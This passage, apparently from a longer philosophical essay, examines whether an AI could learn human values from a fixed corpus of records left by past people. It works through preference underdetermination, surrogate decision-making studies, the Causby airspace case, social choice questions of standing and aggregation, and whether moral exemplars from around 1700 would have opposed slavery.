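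The alternative is to make a claim about fewer people. Yakura and colleagues suggest training a model further on one person's writings up to some date, then testing it on what that person wrote later. This suits Davis's proposal, which needs only a few admirable people. Breen warns that language models have no special access to the inner lives of the people whose published words they trained on, so including private letters would make the test stronger. The test would still cover only matters the person lived long enough to write about.

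## Situations the dead never faced

Premise 4 is that the records determine what people of the past would have wanted in situations they never faced. Suppose the corpus represents everyone fairly, so premise 3 is no longer in doubt. An AI might still have to work out whether Ann, an invented mill worker of 1780, would have taken a job in which a machine recorded her every movement, even though she left no opinion about such jobs.

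*Underdetermination* occurs when several incompatible accounts of a person's preferences fit all the records equally well. The AI may have too few records. If the only one is a letter saying that Ann left a mill for a farm that paid less, the AI can't tell whether she feared the machinery or wanted to live near her mother, though a second letter might show which. The records may also lack the relevant situation. Even a perfect diary of every choice Ann made would contain no job with a machine that watches workers, so more pages of the same kind wouldn't help.

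*Indeterminacy* is a different problem. It arises when there is no fact about what Ann would have preferred, so even a complete record of her thoughts would not contain the answer. If a visitor from the future had described the machine to her, she might have welcomed it after hearing about dishonest foremen and refused it after hearing about prisons.

### A feature that never varied

Economists often describe a person's preferences with a utility function, a formula that scores each option so that the person prefers whichever scores higher. Suppose Ann's is

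utility = *a* × pay + *b* × safety + *c* × *x*

Pay is in shillings a week, and safety is a rating from 0 to 10. *x* is 1 if a machine watches her at work and 0 otherwise. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* show how much she cares about each. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change her rankings, so we can set *a* to 1 and measure the others in shillings. If her diary shows that she would give up at most two shillings a week for an extra point of safety, then *b* is 2.

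In every job Ann considered, *x* was 0, so *c* × *x* was also 0, whatever *c* was. Her old job pays 10 shillings and has a safety rating of 5, so it scores 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. A new job pays 12 shillings and has a rating of 6, but it also has the watching machine, so it scores 12 + 2 × 6 + *c* = 24 + *c*.

| Ann's weight on being watched (*c*) | Fits every choice in her diary? | Old job | New job | Ann prefers |
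|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Yes | 20 | 27 | New job |
| 0 | Yes | 20 | 24 | New job |
| −3 | Yes | 20 | 21 | New job |
| −5 | Yes | 20 | 19 | Old job |
| −10 | Yes | 20 | 14 | Old job |

The answer depends on whether *c* is above −4, and the diary provides no evidence about that. Ordinary software could easily hide this lack of evidence. Many statistical methods keep a weight close to zero unless the data support a larger one, so they would estimate that *c* is 0 and Ann doesn't mind being watched. The 2019 study of moralising gods made a similar mistake when its code turned missing values into zeros.

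The same thing happens with a feature that was always present. Suppose every job Ann could take was within a day's walk of her family. Being near them adds the same amount to every option, so it cancels out of every comparison. We therefore can't tell from her diary whether she would have crossed an ocean for five extra shillings or refused to for fifty.

Features that always change together cause a related problem. If every extra point of safety came with an extra hour outdoors, an AI could learn only the sum of their two weights from the diary. Ann may have cared about safety, time outdoors or both, so if the AI found her a safe job indoors, it couldn't tell whether she would consider it an improvement.

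Researchers have proved general versions of these results for systems that learn a reward function, which plays the same role as Ann's utility. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that several reward functions can fit even an infinite amount of data from one source. This ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same outcome. For example, an AI could advise Ann perfectly well on a choice between two jobs without watching machines, even if it didn't know *c*.

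The problem arises when the environment changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers data that show only an action's average worth across its possible outcomes. Suppose a sailor's choices show that a voyage is worth 5 to him, and half of such voyages get home before winter. Getting home before winter might be worth 10 to him and getting home later 0. The values could also be 0 and 10, if he likes wintering abroad, or 30 and −20, since each pair averages 5. Now suppose a steamship gets home before winter nine times in ten. A voyage on it would be worth 9, 1 or 25 to him, depending on which pair is right. The paper proves that when the odds change like this, such data put essentially no limit on what an action might be worth.

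### What people did and what they wanted

A record of Ann choosing between watched and unwatched work would narrow the range for *c*. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that another problem would remain even if the AI knew what she would do in every possible situation. People make mistakes, so what they do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and the AI sees only what they do.

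Armstrong and Mindermann call the way a person turns wants into actions a *planner*. They prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the person's wants and produce the observed behaviour regardless. Take an invented labourer who spends half his wages on gin every Saturday:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does |
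|---|---|---|
| Gin more than food for his children | Well | Spends half his wages on gin |
| Food for his children more than gin | Well, except when he has just been paid | Spends half his wages on gin |
| Nothing in particular | By habit, whatever he wants | Spends half his wages on gin |
| Food for his children more than gin | By always picking what he wants least | Spends half his wages on gin |

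Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't eliminate the last two rows, even though they look silly. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The programs for someone who always gets what he wants and someone who wants the exact opposite and always fails are almost the same length, because switching between them only means adding two minus signs. Some of the absurd accounts are also among the shortest that fit. The account most of us would accept needs more detail, because it has to describe when and how badly the labourer gives in to temptation.

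That last claim is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, and the proofs assume a reasonable programming language, though nobody has defined what makes one reasonable. But simplicity would be a poor guide even if the sensible account were only as simple as its opposite. They add that if the AI assumes nothing about how people err, then for any policy it follows, some set of wants makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Regret here is how far the result falls short of the best the AI could have achieved for the person.

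*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) warns that an AI trained on behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then promote them. An AI that mistook the labourer's drinking for a value would make gin cheaper. His letters might help, if he wrote on Sundays that he was ashamed. But writing is also behaviour, so the AI would have to assume that his letters reflected his values better than his drinking on Saturdays did.

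Armstrong and Mindermann think that people can routinely judge one another's wants and weaknesses because they share what the two call normative assumptions, which nobody can derive from observation alone. They also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The people of 1650 may well have differed from us at least as much. If an AI's designers supply their own idea of weakness of will, some of what the AI attributes to the dead will come from the designers. If they use the idea current in 1650, they first have to recover it from the same records the AI learns from.

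### Landowners and aircraft

Landowners' rights to the air are a real example of a feature that hardly varied until aircraft were invented. Common law had long held that whoever owns the land also owns everything above it, up to the sky. Before then, it made little difference whether anyone meant this literally. An owner who claimed the whole sky and an owner who claimed only the air he could use would both build barns, plant trees and object when a neighbour's roof hung over the fence.

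The Causby family kept chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1942 American military aircraft, including heavy bombers, began landing there. The approved landing path passed 67 feet above the family's house and 18 feet above their tallest tree. The noise and glare kept the family awake and frightened the chickens so much that they flew into walls. About 150 died, and the Causbys gave up the business. They sued the government for taking their property without paying for it.

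In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court rejected the old doctrine but ruled for the family by five votes to two. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority that ownership up to the sky "has no place in the modern world", because it would expose the operator of every transcontinental flight to countless lawsuits. But he held that owners must control the "immediate reaches" of the air above their land, since otherwise they couldn't build, plant trees or even run fences. Flights are a taking if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land. The Court declined to say how high the immediate reaches go. It sent the case back because the lower court hadn't established what kind of right to fly the government had taken, or whether it was permanent.

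One could say that the Court discovered what landowners had wanted all along. They had always used the air just above the ground for light, trees and buildings, and the ruling protected those uses while ending their claim to the higher air, which had never been useful to them. The Causbys' experience fits this account. According to Justice Hugo Black's dissent, private planes had crossed their land since 1934 and disturbed them less than the bombers, which were larger, louder and more frequent. That suggests they minded the noise and glare more than the crossing itself.

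But much of the ruling was new. Douglas called it "a case of first impression", meaning one the Court had not faced before. He relied on the public's interest in air travel and on acts of Congress from 1926 and 1938 that opened the navigable airspace to everyone. No landowner of 1700 had weighed his claim to the sky against either of these. Black would have left the whole adjustment to Congress. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Douglas's colleagues had expected a narrow opinion from him, and that it is still unclear why he wrote a sweeping one. If the ruling had only uncovered an existing preference, its scope would have depended less on who wrote it.

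The old uses of land explain why owners kept the lower air, but someone still had to decide how much air travel was worth and where to draw the boundary. The Court had the authority to decide this, and it was answering a question about the Constitution, not about what earlier landowners wanted. An AI that used a fixed corpus to settle the same question would be making a similar decision while claiming to report one that had already been made.

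### Predicting what an absent person would want

Doctors face a version of premise 4 whenever a patient can no longer make decisions. In many countries they turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who must choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls this the "counterfactual question" and separates it from the moral claim that doctors should follow the answer. Surrogates have advantages over any historian, since they have often known the patient for decades and live in the same society.

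*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers in those studies described hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked the patients which treatments they would want. The surrogates separately guessed the patients' answers, and were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either.

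The finding about discussion is less secure than the overall figure. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates did better if they had heard the patient talk about preferences or values. Its median agreement is 71%, close to the earlier average, but the results range from 33% to 100%.

People have tried to improve on surrogates by using statistics. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a crude rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. It used no information about the individual patient, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4%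 for surrogates in the same scenarios.

A rule like this succeeds by giving everyone the majority's answer, so it is wrong about everyone in the minority. Both figures are well above 68%, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the scenarios available to them were easier than the rest because the public had heard of things like comas and resuscitation. If so, accuracy falls as situations become less familiar, which is a reason to doubt predictions of what people who died before electricity would have thought about machines.

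In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues trained models on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, but the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

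Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further and train a language model on the patient's own writing. They haven't finished a prototype, but they cite a study in which a model given people's interviews predicted their preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, which is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. This is the most encouraging result here for learning from personal records, although the interviewees were alive and could be asked more questions.

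*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) objects that such a model is redundant if the patient wrote something relevant, because people can read it with its context intact. If the patient didn't, the paper argues, the model will produce something plausible that rests at best on what similar people want. The first half of the objection is weaker for a large archive, which no one could read in full, but the second half applies fully to Ann. A model trained on her diary would write in her style about watching machines, but the opinion it gave would come from something other than the diary.

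Researchers could calculate all these accuracy figures only because they could ask the patients. Earp and colleagues point out that once someone has really lost the capacity to decide, nobody can confirm a prediction, and a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness. They recommend comparing methods on people who can still answer, and accepting that some uncertainty will remain. Designers could test an AI on living people this way, but success wouldn't show that it could predict what people in 1700 would have wanted.

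### When there may be nothing to find

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. Some of these patients presumably had a firm preference that later changed. Others may never have had one, and gave whatever answer came to mind when a researcher asked.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments that suggest the second explanation is common. In one, the order of the questions affected what people said about their own values. In another, people said which choice they thought was rational, then sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If Ann's verdict on the watching machine would have depended on such things, there may be no real verdict to find.

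Commenters on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a forum post on value learning, disagree about whether people already have values about the distant future. One separates narrow values, such as having a pleasant time now, from ambitious values about how the universe should be in the long run. He thinks people already have most of their narrow values, but that their preferences about the distant future don't exist in enough detail to act on until they have reflected at length. Another replies that the values are already implicit in how a person's brain works, and that something like Occam's razor should pick out the natural interpretation. He asks why anyone should otherwise care what the reflection produces.

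Armstrong and Mindermann's result undermines the appeal to Occam's razor, at least if the razor means choosing the shortest description. The question about caring is harder to dismiss. Still, a person's values can settle many new cases and leave others open. Ann would not have wanted someone to poison her with a chemical invented in 1950. Her values settle that case because only the means of poisoning is new. They are more likely to leave a case open when a new option forces a choice between things she never had to trade off, such as her privacy and protection from a dishonest foreman.

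A closed corpus looks the same whether Ann had an opinion that she never expressed or had none at all. If she had one, the designers might look for it in other records of her life, but if she had none, whatever the AI concludes is a choice that somebody else has made on her behalf.

### Extending stated principles

People leave records of their reasons as well as their choices, and those reasons can apply to cases they never imagined. In their grievance list of 1789, the villagers of Lassay asked that a public registry charge no more than it cost to run. That principle applies easily to a government website. Similarly, if Ann had written that nobody should spy on an honest worker, we could be fairly confident that *c* was negative without seeing her choose.

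*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses the airspace case to argue that an AI needs such reasons. A system that had learned only that people favoured ownership up to the sky could not explain why they might accept a lower limit once aeroplanes existed. A system that had learned what the ownership was for might infer that landowners would lose little and everyone could travel. Sotala presents the case as a victory for air travel and doesn't mention that the Causbys won, but their win supports his point, because the purposes of ownership also explain why the bombers were too low.

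The airspace case also shows a problem with this reply. The common law principle was clear, but applying it as stated would have let any farmer block an air route. The Court reached a sensible result by setting the words aside in favour of a purpose it attributed to them, and someone has to decide when to do that. People also tend to state principles broadly because the awkward exceptions haven't come up yet, so broad wording from 1700 is weak evidence that its author would have insisted on it in 2030. Principles can conflict, too. A worker who wrote against spying on honest people may also have written that employers must protect women from assault, and her letters may not show which she would have put first if the same machine spied on workers and protected women.

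### Reasoning on behalf of the dead

An AI could work out what Ann would think if she knew the facts and had time to reflect, instead of applying her principles as she left them. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* says that Davis's rule amounts to applying coherent extrapolated volition to some dead people. Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The post expresses doubt that anyone knows what the wise dead would have thought of crude computer emulations of human brains, or of tiny robots that give wild animals morphine to prevent suffering.

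Idealised reasoning is attractive because many of the mistakes people made in the past were about facts. It seems unfair to hold a physician of 1750 to a view of contagion that he might well have dropped if he had seen the nineteenth-century evidence that germs cause disease. When someone held an opinion because they lacked a single fact, correcting the opinion is a modest step.

Ann needs to learn many facts to understand a machine that watches her, and the order in which she learns them may affect what she concludes. The AI, or whoever designs the imagined course of study, chooses that order. This allows the manipulation that learning from the dead was meant to prevent. Nobody can persuade a woman who died in 1820, but an AI can easily persuade a simulation of her, and it can choose the simulation's conclusion by choosing which arguments the simulation hears. Designers could fix the procedure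 in advance, but then their choice of procedure would determine much of what her records were supposed to determine.

A commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* raises a further difficulty about reflection in general. If we trusted a process of reflection enough to let it construct people's long-term preferences, we could use it directly to decide what the AI should do. Ann's diary would then be one of its inputs and no longer the source of the AI's values.

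### Acting only where every reading agrees

A more cautious AI could leave the gaps unfilled. Under a unanimity rule, it acts only if every account of a person's preferences that fits all the records favours the action. It is similarly cautious to draw a conclusion only when the whole of Manski's range supports it.

Ann's new job scores 4 + *c* more than her old one. Suppose historians have good reason to think that *c* is between −3 and +3. The new job is then between 1 and 7 points better, so it is better on every reading and the AI may offer it. If they can say only that *c* is between −6 and +4, the new job could be from 2 points worse to 8 points better, and the AI must leave her in her old job.

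Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a related rule that lets the AI act more often. They observe that most current methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data and treat it as correct. Their own method considers every reward function that fits and chooses the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. With *c* between −6 and +4, Ann's worst possible loss is 2 points if she is moved and 8 if she stays. If the AI must choose between the two, it moves her, even though staying would be better for her under some of the reward functions that fit.

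The smallest worst-case loss also serves as a warning. Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the data for the task, and say that if it is too large, one must collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. Someone with a fixed corpus can't collect more. If nothing limits *c*, moving Ann and keeping her could both lead to unlimited losses, so the method offers no protection.

The unanimity rule works best for the extreme cases that concerned Davis. People of the past made countless choices that showed how much they wanted themselves and their children to live. An option that kills everyone does so badly on those recorded features that only an enormous weight on some new feature could make up for it, and ruling out such a weight takes very little historical judgment.

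In subtler cases, the rule does great harm. On some readings, a devout villager in 1700 would have refused a vaccine that worked by a method nobody then understood, because he saw it as interference with Providence. On others, he would have begged for it. Because the readings disagree, the AI withholds the vaccine, and people die of the disease. The readings may also disagree about withholding it, so the designers have to specify what the AI does when no option has unanimous support. Usually they will have it leave things as they are, which protects the state of the world when the AI starts, even though none of the dead chose to protect it.

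The rule also can't start from the records alone. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any set of wants can fit any behaviour, so every action, even rescuing a drowning child, goes against what the dead wanted under some reading of the records. Someone must first decide which readings are too absurd to count, and the rule is only as cautious as that decision.

### When the people affected are missing

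So far we have assumed that Ann's diary is perfect. Real mill workers mostly left no records, and gaps in who left records can create gaps in what the records cover. Dust, for example, differed greatly from one workroom to another. Mill hands knew how much they hated it, and some took lower wages to avoid it. But if only mill owners left records, and they never worked in the dust, it is absent from the recorded choices, just as the watching machine is absent from Ann's. How much people value avoiding dust is then underdetermined, even though thousands of workers revealed it through the wages they accepted, because none of them is in the corpus.

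The result can be worse if the owners had a little experience of dust. In an invented town, owners are 10% of the population and mill hands are 90%. A new factory would raise everybody's income, adding 2 points to each person's welfare, but would fill the air with dust. The owners live upwind, and their letters show that dust lowers their welfare by half a point each, while it lowers each mill hand's by 6 points. The factory therefore leaves an owner 1.5 points better off and a mill hand 4 points worse off, for an average of 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.45. An AI that learned the weight of dust from the owners and applied it to everyone would estimate the average at +1.5.

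Reweighting can't repair this, because there are no recorded mill hands to give more weight to. Evidence from other people sometimes can. If a wage book shows that employers had to pay five shillings extra to fill the dusty rooms, the hands evidently minded a good deal, although the poorest may have accepted the money because they had no choice. Whether such evidence exists depends partly on who had standing to complain. The Causbys owned land and could claim that the government had taken some of it, so we know how many chickens they lost. A lodger in their house would have lost as much sleep but, without land, couldn't have made that claim.

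The unanimity rule also fails when people are missing from the records. If the AI builds its readings only from the owners' letters, the factory may be good on every reading, and the rule would then permit it even though nine-tenths of the town would have objected. If the AI instead considers every attitude the missing mill hands might have had toward dust, it can't build the factory, because on some readings they disliked dust. It also can't clean the air in an existing factory, because on other readings they liked it. To exclude those other readings, the designers would have to add that people dislike breathing dust, which they know from their own experience and not from the corpus.

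## Should the record represent everyone?

Selection bias is an error relative to a target population, so the missing mill hands are a fault in the invented town's records only if their opinions should count. Similarly, biographies of twelve admirable Victorians are a poor sample of Victorian Britain but a nearly complete record of those twelve people. An AI's designers can't use statistics to decide whom the target population should include.

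There are at least four possible targets. The AI could learn from everyone who lived, in proportion to their numbers. It could learn from a few chosen exemplars, as Davis proposed, or only from people alive now. Or it could learn what people of the past would have valued without their ignorance and the injustices of their time.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) examines plans for an AI to take its ethics from society as a whole. Baum argues that society has no single combined view for an AI to find, because the result depends on three earlier decisions: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those people think (*measurement*), and how to combine their views (*aggregation*). The designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because any method it used to consult people would already include some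 and exclude others. Baum compares the problem with women's suffrage, since women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum considers whether children, future generations, animals, ecosystems and AI systems should have standing, but does not discuss the dead. His three questions still show where the possible targets differ.

| Target | Standing | Measurement | Aggregation |
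|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who lived | All past people, recorded or not | Surviving records, corrected for missing people | One person, one vote, perhaps within each century |
| Chosen exemplars | A few people the designers admire | Biographies and letters | Whatever most of them would have seriously disapproved of, in Davis's rule |
| Only the living | People alive when the AI acts | Surveys, votes and behaviour | Any method that a democracy might use |
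| Corrected past values | Past people as they would have been in better conditions | Records, plus inferences about what those people would have thought | Any of these methods, after deciding which views need correcting |

Even for one living person, the values a designer finds can depend on how they are measured. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car could copy her driving or ask her how people ought to drive, and a designer could defend either result as her true view. With the dead, designers often have to use whichever kind of evidence survived.

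Training on text usually means learning from every word in an archive. This is also a choice about aggregation, because it gives more influence to people who wrote more. Similarly, in 2016, a small number of persistent users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post obscenities. Baum calls this a "vote early and often" principle.

### Votes for the dead

The English writer G. K. Chesterton made the best-known case for counting everyone in *Orthodoxy* (1908). He thought that ordinary people should decide the most important matters, such as marriage, bringing up children and the laws of the state. He saw tradition as the same principle applied to the past, "giving votes to the most obscure of all classes, our ancestors", and called it "the democracy of the dead". He argued that a man shouldn't lose his vote through the accident of death any more than through the accident of birth.

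Chesterton's argument counts against using a written archive for this purpose. He trusted a village's legends more than a history book, because he thought the sane majority of the village made the legends and the one madman wrote the book. The obscure ancestors he wanted to include left the fewest records, so an AI that learned from the raw archive would give most of the weight to the people who wrote books. He also wanted the dead "at our councils", where living people could argue with them instead of letting them decide alone.

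How much the missing people matter depends on the reason for counting everyone. One reason Baum discusses is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. On this view, a washerwoman missing from the corpus has lost her say, even if she would have agreed with everyone who wrote. Another reason is that a crowd may judge better than a few people. In that case, her absence matters only if including her would improve the result, and Baum points out that judging whether it improved requires a standard that didn't come from the crowd.

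The procedural reason might apply to the dead, even though an AI can't make them hungry or frightened. In *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle* (2020), the political philosopher Andreas Bengtson argued that decisions can affect them. The all-affected principle gives everyone whose interests a decision affects a part in making it. Bengtson says that most philosophers think events can harm people after their death, and that the law can change a dead person's position. For example, Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, received 141 patents after he died. Unlike people who are not yet born, the dead also had a chance to state their wishes, so a trustee could vote as a will directed.

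Even if Bengtson's argument works, it supports less than Chesterton wanted. A woman who died in 1700 might deserve a say about her grave or the chapel she paid for, but hardly about today's speed limits. Bengtson himself has since argued, with Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, that the all-affected principle lacks a sound basis.

Counting everyone equally would also leave the living with very little influence. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, some 55 billion of them before AD 1. The early figures are little better than guesses, but if they are roughly right, the dead outnumber the living by about 13 to one, and nearly half of everyone who ever lived had almost no chance of appearing in a corpus of text. A large share of those ever born died as small children, before forming any values to record.

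Designers could reduce the influence of populous periods by giving each century equal weight, as the US Senate gives every state two seats regardless of population. Someone born in a populous century would then count for less than someone born in a less populous one. Nothing in the archive shows whether this is fairer than counting each person equally.

### Only the living

Barry Lam argues in *Is it moral to respect the wishes of the dead above the living* (2017) that the living should decide what is best for the living. He accepts that a promise to a dying person has some moral weight, but not that it overrides everything else. He also suspects that people honour the wishes of the dead because they want later generations to honour theirs, which he calls vanity.

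Lam asks readers to imagine a country where people can use their wills to vote in every election after their death. A supporter of a white separatist candidate could then keep voting against the living forever. A fixed corpus that governed an AI would have a similar effect. *La democratie post mortem* proposes a limited version, in which each adult gets ten votes to use over a lifetime and can leave any unused votes to a chosen proxy. The dead would then have some influence until those votes ran out.

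Living people are also much easier to study. Researchers can choose them at random and ask them about new situations, and the people studied can complain if the AI misunderstands them. Studying them would avoid many of the problems with missing records, although some people would still refuse to answer and others would lie.

But the incentive to manipulate would return. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's values to bias AI systems that follow those values. His institute, GCRI, adds in a summary that manipulators could even change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide. An AI with enough power could do the same.

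Designers could record a random sample of living people and then close the corpus, but eighty years later nearly everyone in the sample would be dead. Anyone who believes that only the living should count would then have to reopen the corpus and record new people, whom AI systems might have influenced for decades.

Restricting standing to the living also excludes people who aren't born yet. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 called it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only its present members' preferences. Baum objects that future generations could vastly outnumber the present one and would have to live with the pollution and shortages it left them.

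### Exemplars and the morality of 1700

If an AI learns values from moral exemplars, the record doesn't have to represent everyone. A child can learn kindness by copying a kind aunt, without knowing how kind the rest of her family is. This method leaves people out deliberately, and biographies can provide far more evidence about each exemplar than an archive has about most labourers. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes how an AI might learn good conduct from a moral expert, much as a robot can learn a task by watching a skilled person. But he points out that somebody must first decide who the expert is.

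Slavery is a fair test of the exemplar view because Davis claimed that his rule would prevent it. He did not say outright that the morality of 1700 would also prevent it, but if it would not, his preference for that morality over an AI's own is much less reassuring.

Many of the most admired people of that time accepted slavery. John Locke opened his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) by calling slavery so vile that an Englishman could hardly defend it. Yet he had held shares in the Royal African Company, which shipped enslaved Africans to the Americas, and had helped draft a constitution for Carolina that gave every freeman absolute power over his slaves. Historians still argue about how he reconciled these positions. The law was clearer, as the documents in Schlager Group's *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting* show. Virginia decided in 1662 that the children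 of enslaved women would be slaves too, and it also ruled that baptism did not free anyone.

People rarely wrote defences of slavery when few others were attacking it, but a quarrel between two Massachusetts judges produced one. One of the judges, Samuel Sewall, wrote *The Selling of Joseph* (1700), which answered a common claim that Africans were descended from Cham, a son of Noah, and so were under a biblical curse of slavery. Sewall replied that nobody should volunteer to carry out God's vengeance. He held that all men, as sons of Adam, "have equal rights unto Liberty", as quoted on the Long Road to Justice page on *The Selling of Joseph*.

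John Saffin answered Sewall the next year in *A Brief and Candid Answer* (1701), which defended slavery. Saffin had a personal reason to be angry. He had promised to free Adam, a man he enslaved, and then broken the promise, and Sewall was helping Adam take him to court.

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, sent an earlier protest to their local meeting of Quakers, a Protestant group that later became known for opposing slavery. According to Bryn Mawr College's *Protest, 1688*, they argued that people should treat others as they want to be treated, whatever their "generation, descent or Colour". They also argued that anyone who thinks stealing is wrong must refuse to buy stolen people. Miami University's *1688 Germantown Protest* (2026) reports that the local meeting passed the protest up to the Yearly Meeting in Philadelphia, which declined to comment.

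Both antislavery protests were nearly lost. The Massachusetts Historical Society's page on *The Selling of Joseph* shows the only surviving copy of Sewall's pamphlet, the first antislavery tract published in New England. The Germantown protest was forgotten until 1844, so a corpus compiled in 1840 would not have included it.

These protests also show how many of their readers thought about slavery. In *Germantown Friends' Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, the settlers wrote of sailors who feared that a strange ship might be Turkish and that its crew would sell them into slavery. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *The Selling of Joseph*, Sewall made a similar appeal to New Englanders who grieved for friends and relatives held captive in Africa, asking whether they were not guilty of the same thing. Such arguments work only on people who already object to the enslavement of their own kind. An AI guided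 by the recorded morality of 1700 would therefore probably have refused to enslave English gentlemen, but whether it would have refused to enslave anyone else depends on whom it counted as part of its own group.

### What enslaved people's resistance adds

Few words of enslaved people survive from around 1700, but their actions show what many of them thought. Adam pursued his case until a court declared him free in 1703. In Brazil, runaways built a group of settlements called Palmares, which held out against Dutch and Portuguese attacks for most of the seventeenth century. Historians estimate that captives rebelled on perhaps one slaving voyage in ten. The Germantown settlers gave the danger of rebellion as a reason to end slavery, according to Schlager Group.

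People who risked torture and death to escape plainly rejected their own enslavement, but their actions are weaker evidence that they opposed slavery in general. In Jamaica, communities of escaped slaves and their descendants, known as Maroons, fought the British until they won a treaty in 1739. The treaty recognised their freedom but required them to return later runaways.

Including enslaved people could reverse the verdict on slavery. Around 1700, they outnumbered Europeans in Barbados by more than two to one. A vote of the whole island would presumably have ended their enslavement, but most of the island's surviving papers come from people who profited from it. Even so, a majority can outvote the people it harms, so a vote across the whole English empire might still have kept slavery.

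Counting how strongly people feel can protect an outvoted minority. Suppose enslaved people are 10% of an imaginary empire, and slavery lowers the welfare of each by 50 points while everyone else gains 2 points from cheap sugar. Slavery would win a vote nine to one, but its average effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.2 points per person. Baum notes that this approach requires a way to compare how strongly different people feel. Records from 1700 rarely make that comparison possible, especially for the people who suffered most.

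### Choosing the dissenters

A defender of Davis can reply that the designers could fill the list with people like the Germantown settlers instead of Locke or Saffin. An AI that followed the rule would then refuse to enslave anyone.

But the designers would choose those people because they already know that slavery is wrong. Teaching American History's *1688* says that Quakers discussed the protest at the highest levels of their church but took no action at any level. Designers who shared the outlook of 1688 would have been more likely to choose the leaders of that church than the four settlers who protested. The protection against slavery would therefore come from the judgement of living people, not from the morality of 1700.

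The exemplars could still be useful. Living people could choose them once, before an AI could influence the choice, and then keep the list fixed. But a direct prohibition would be a simpler way to rule out slavery. The exemplars could add something only on questions the designers hadn't considered, and the designers would have had no reason to check the exemplars' views on those questions.

Someone who was right about slavery could easily be wrong about other things. Sewall's pamphlet also contained racist arguments about Black workers competing with white ones, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society. UNC Press Blog's *Seawall's Secret* (2023) claims that he placed at least fourteen advertisements over the next three decades, offering more than two dozen enslaved Africans for sale. One advertisement names the seller as "Mr. Samuel Sewall Merchant", so the claim depends on the merchant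 and the judge being the same man.

The Germantown protest also contains an exception, as it demands "liberty of the body" for everyone except "evil-doers". That exception was ordinary in a protest about kidnapping innocent people, but it would matter a great deal if an AI decided who counted as an evil-doer.

### People who asked for little

Suppose an archive contained an honest statement of wishes from every person who ever lived. It would have no selection bias, but some people would still have fitted their wishes to what seemed possible. Philosophers call such wishes *adaptive preferences*. In a passage that Gabriel quotes, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen writes that a person with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone raised in better circumstances. Gabriel warns that an AI that responded to adaptive preferences could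 be acting on "heavily compromised" data.

Sen illustrated a related effect with a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but under 3% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows were probably in worse health. The survey covered people's health rather than their wishes, but an official who sent doctors wherever people complained would have sent nearly all the doctors to the men.

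An AI could make a similar mistake by giving people exactly what they asked for. In an invented parish, a labourer earns £10 a year and asks for £1 more because he has never known a labourer to get a bigger rise. A gentleman with £200 a year asks for another £40. If the AI grants both requests, it has satisfied the two men equally by its own measure, but the gentleman's income rises from 20 times the labourer's to almost 22 times.

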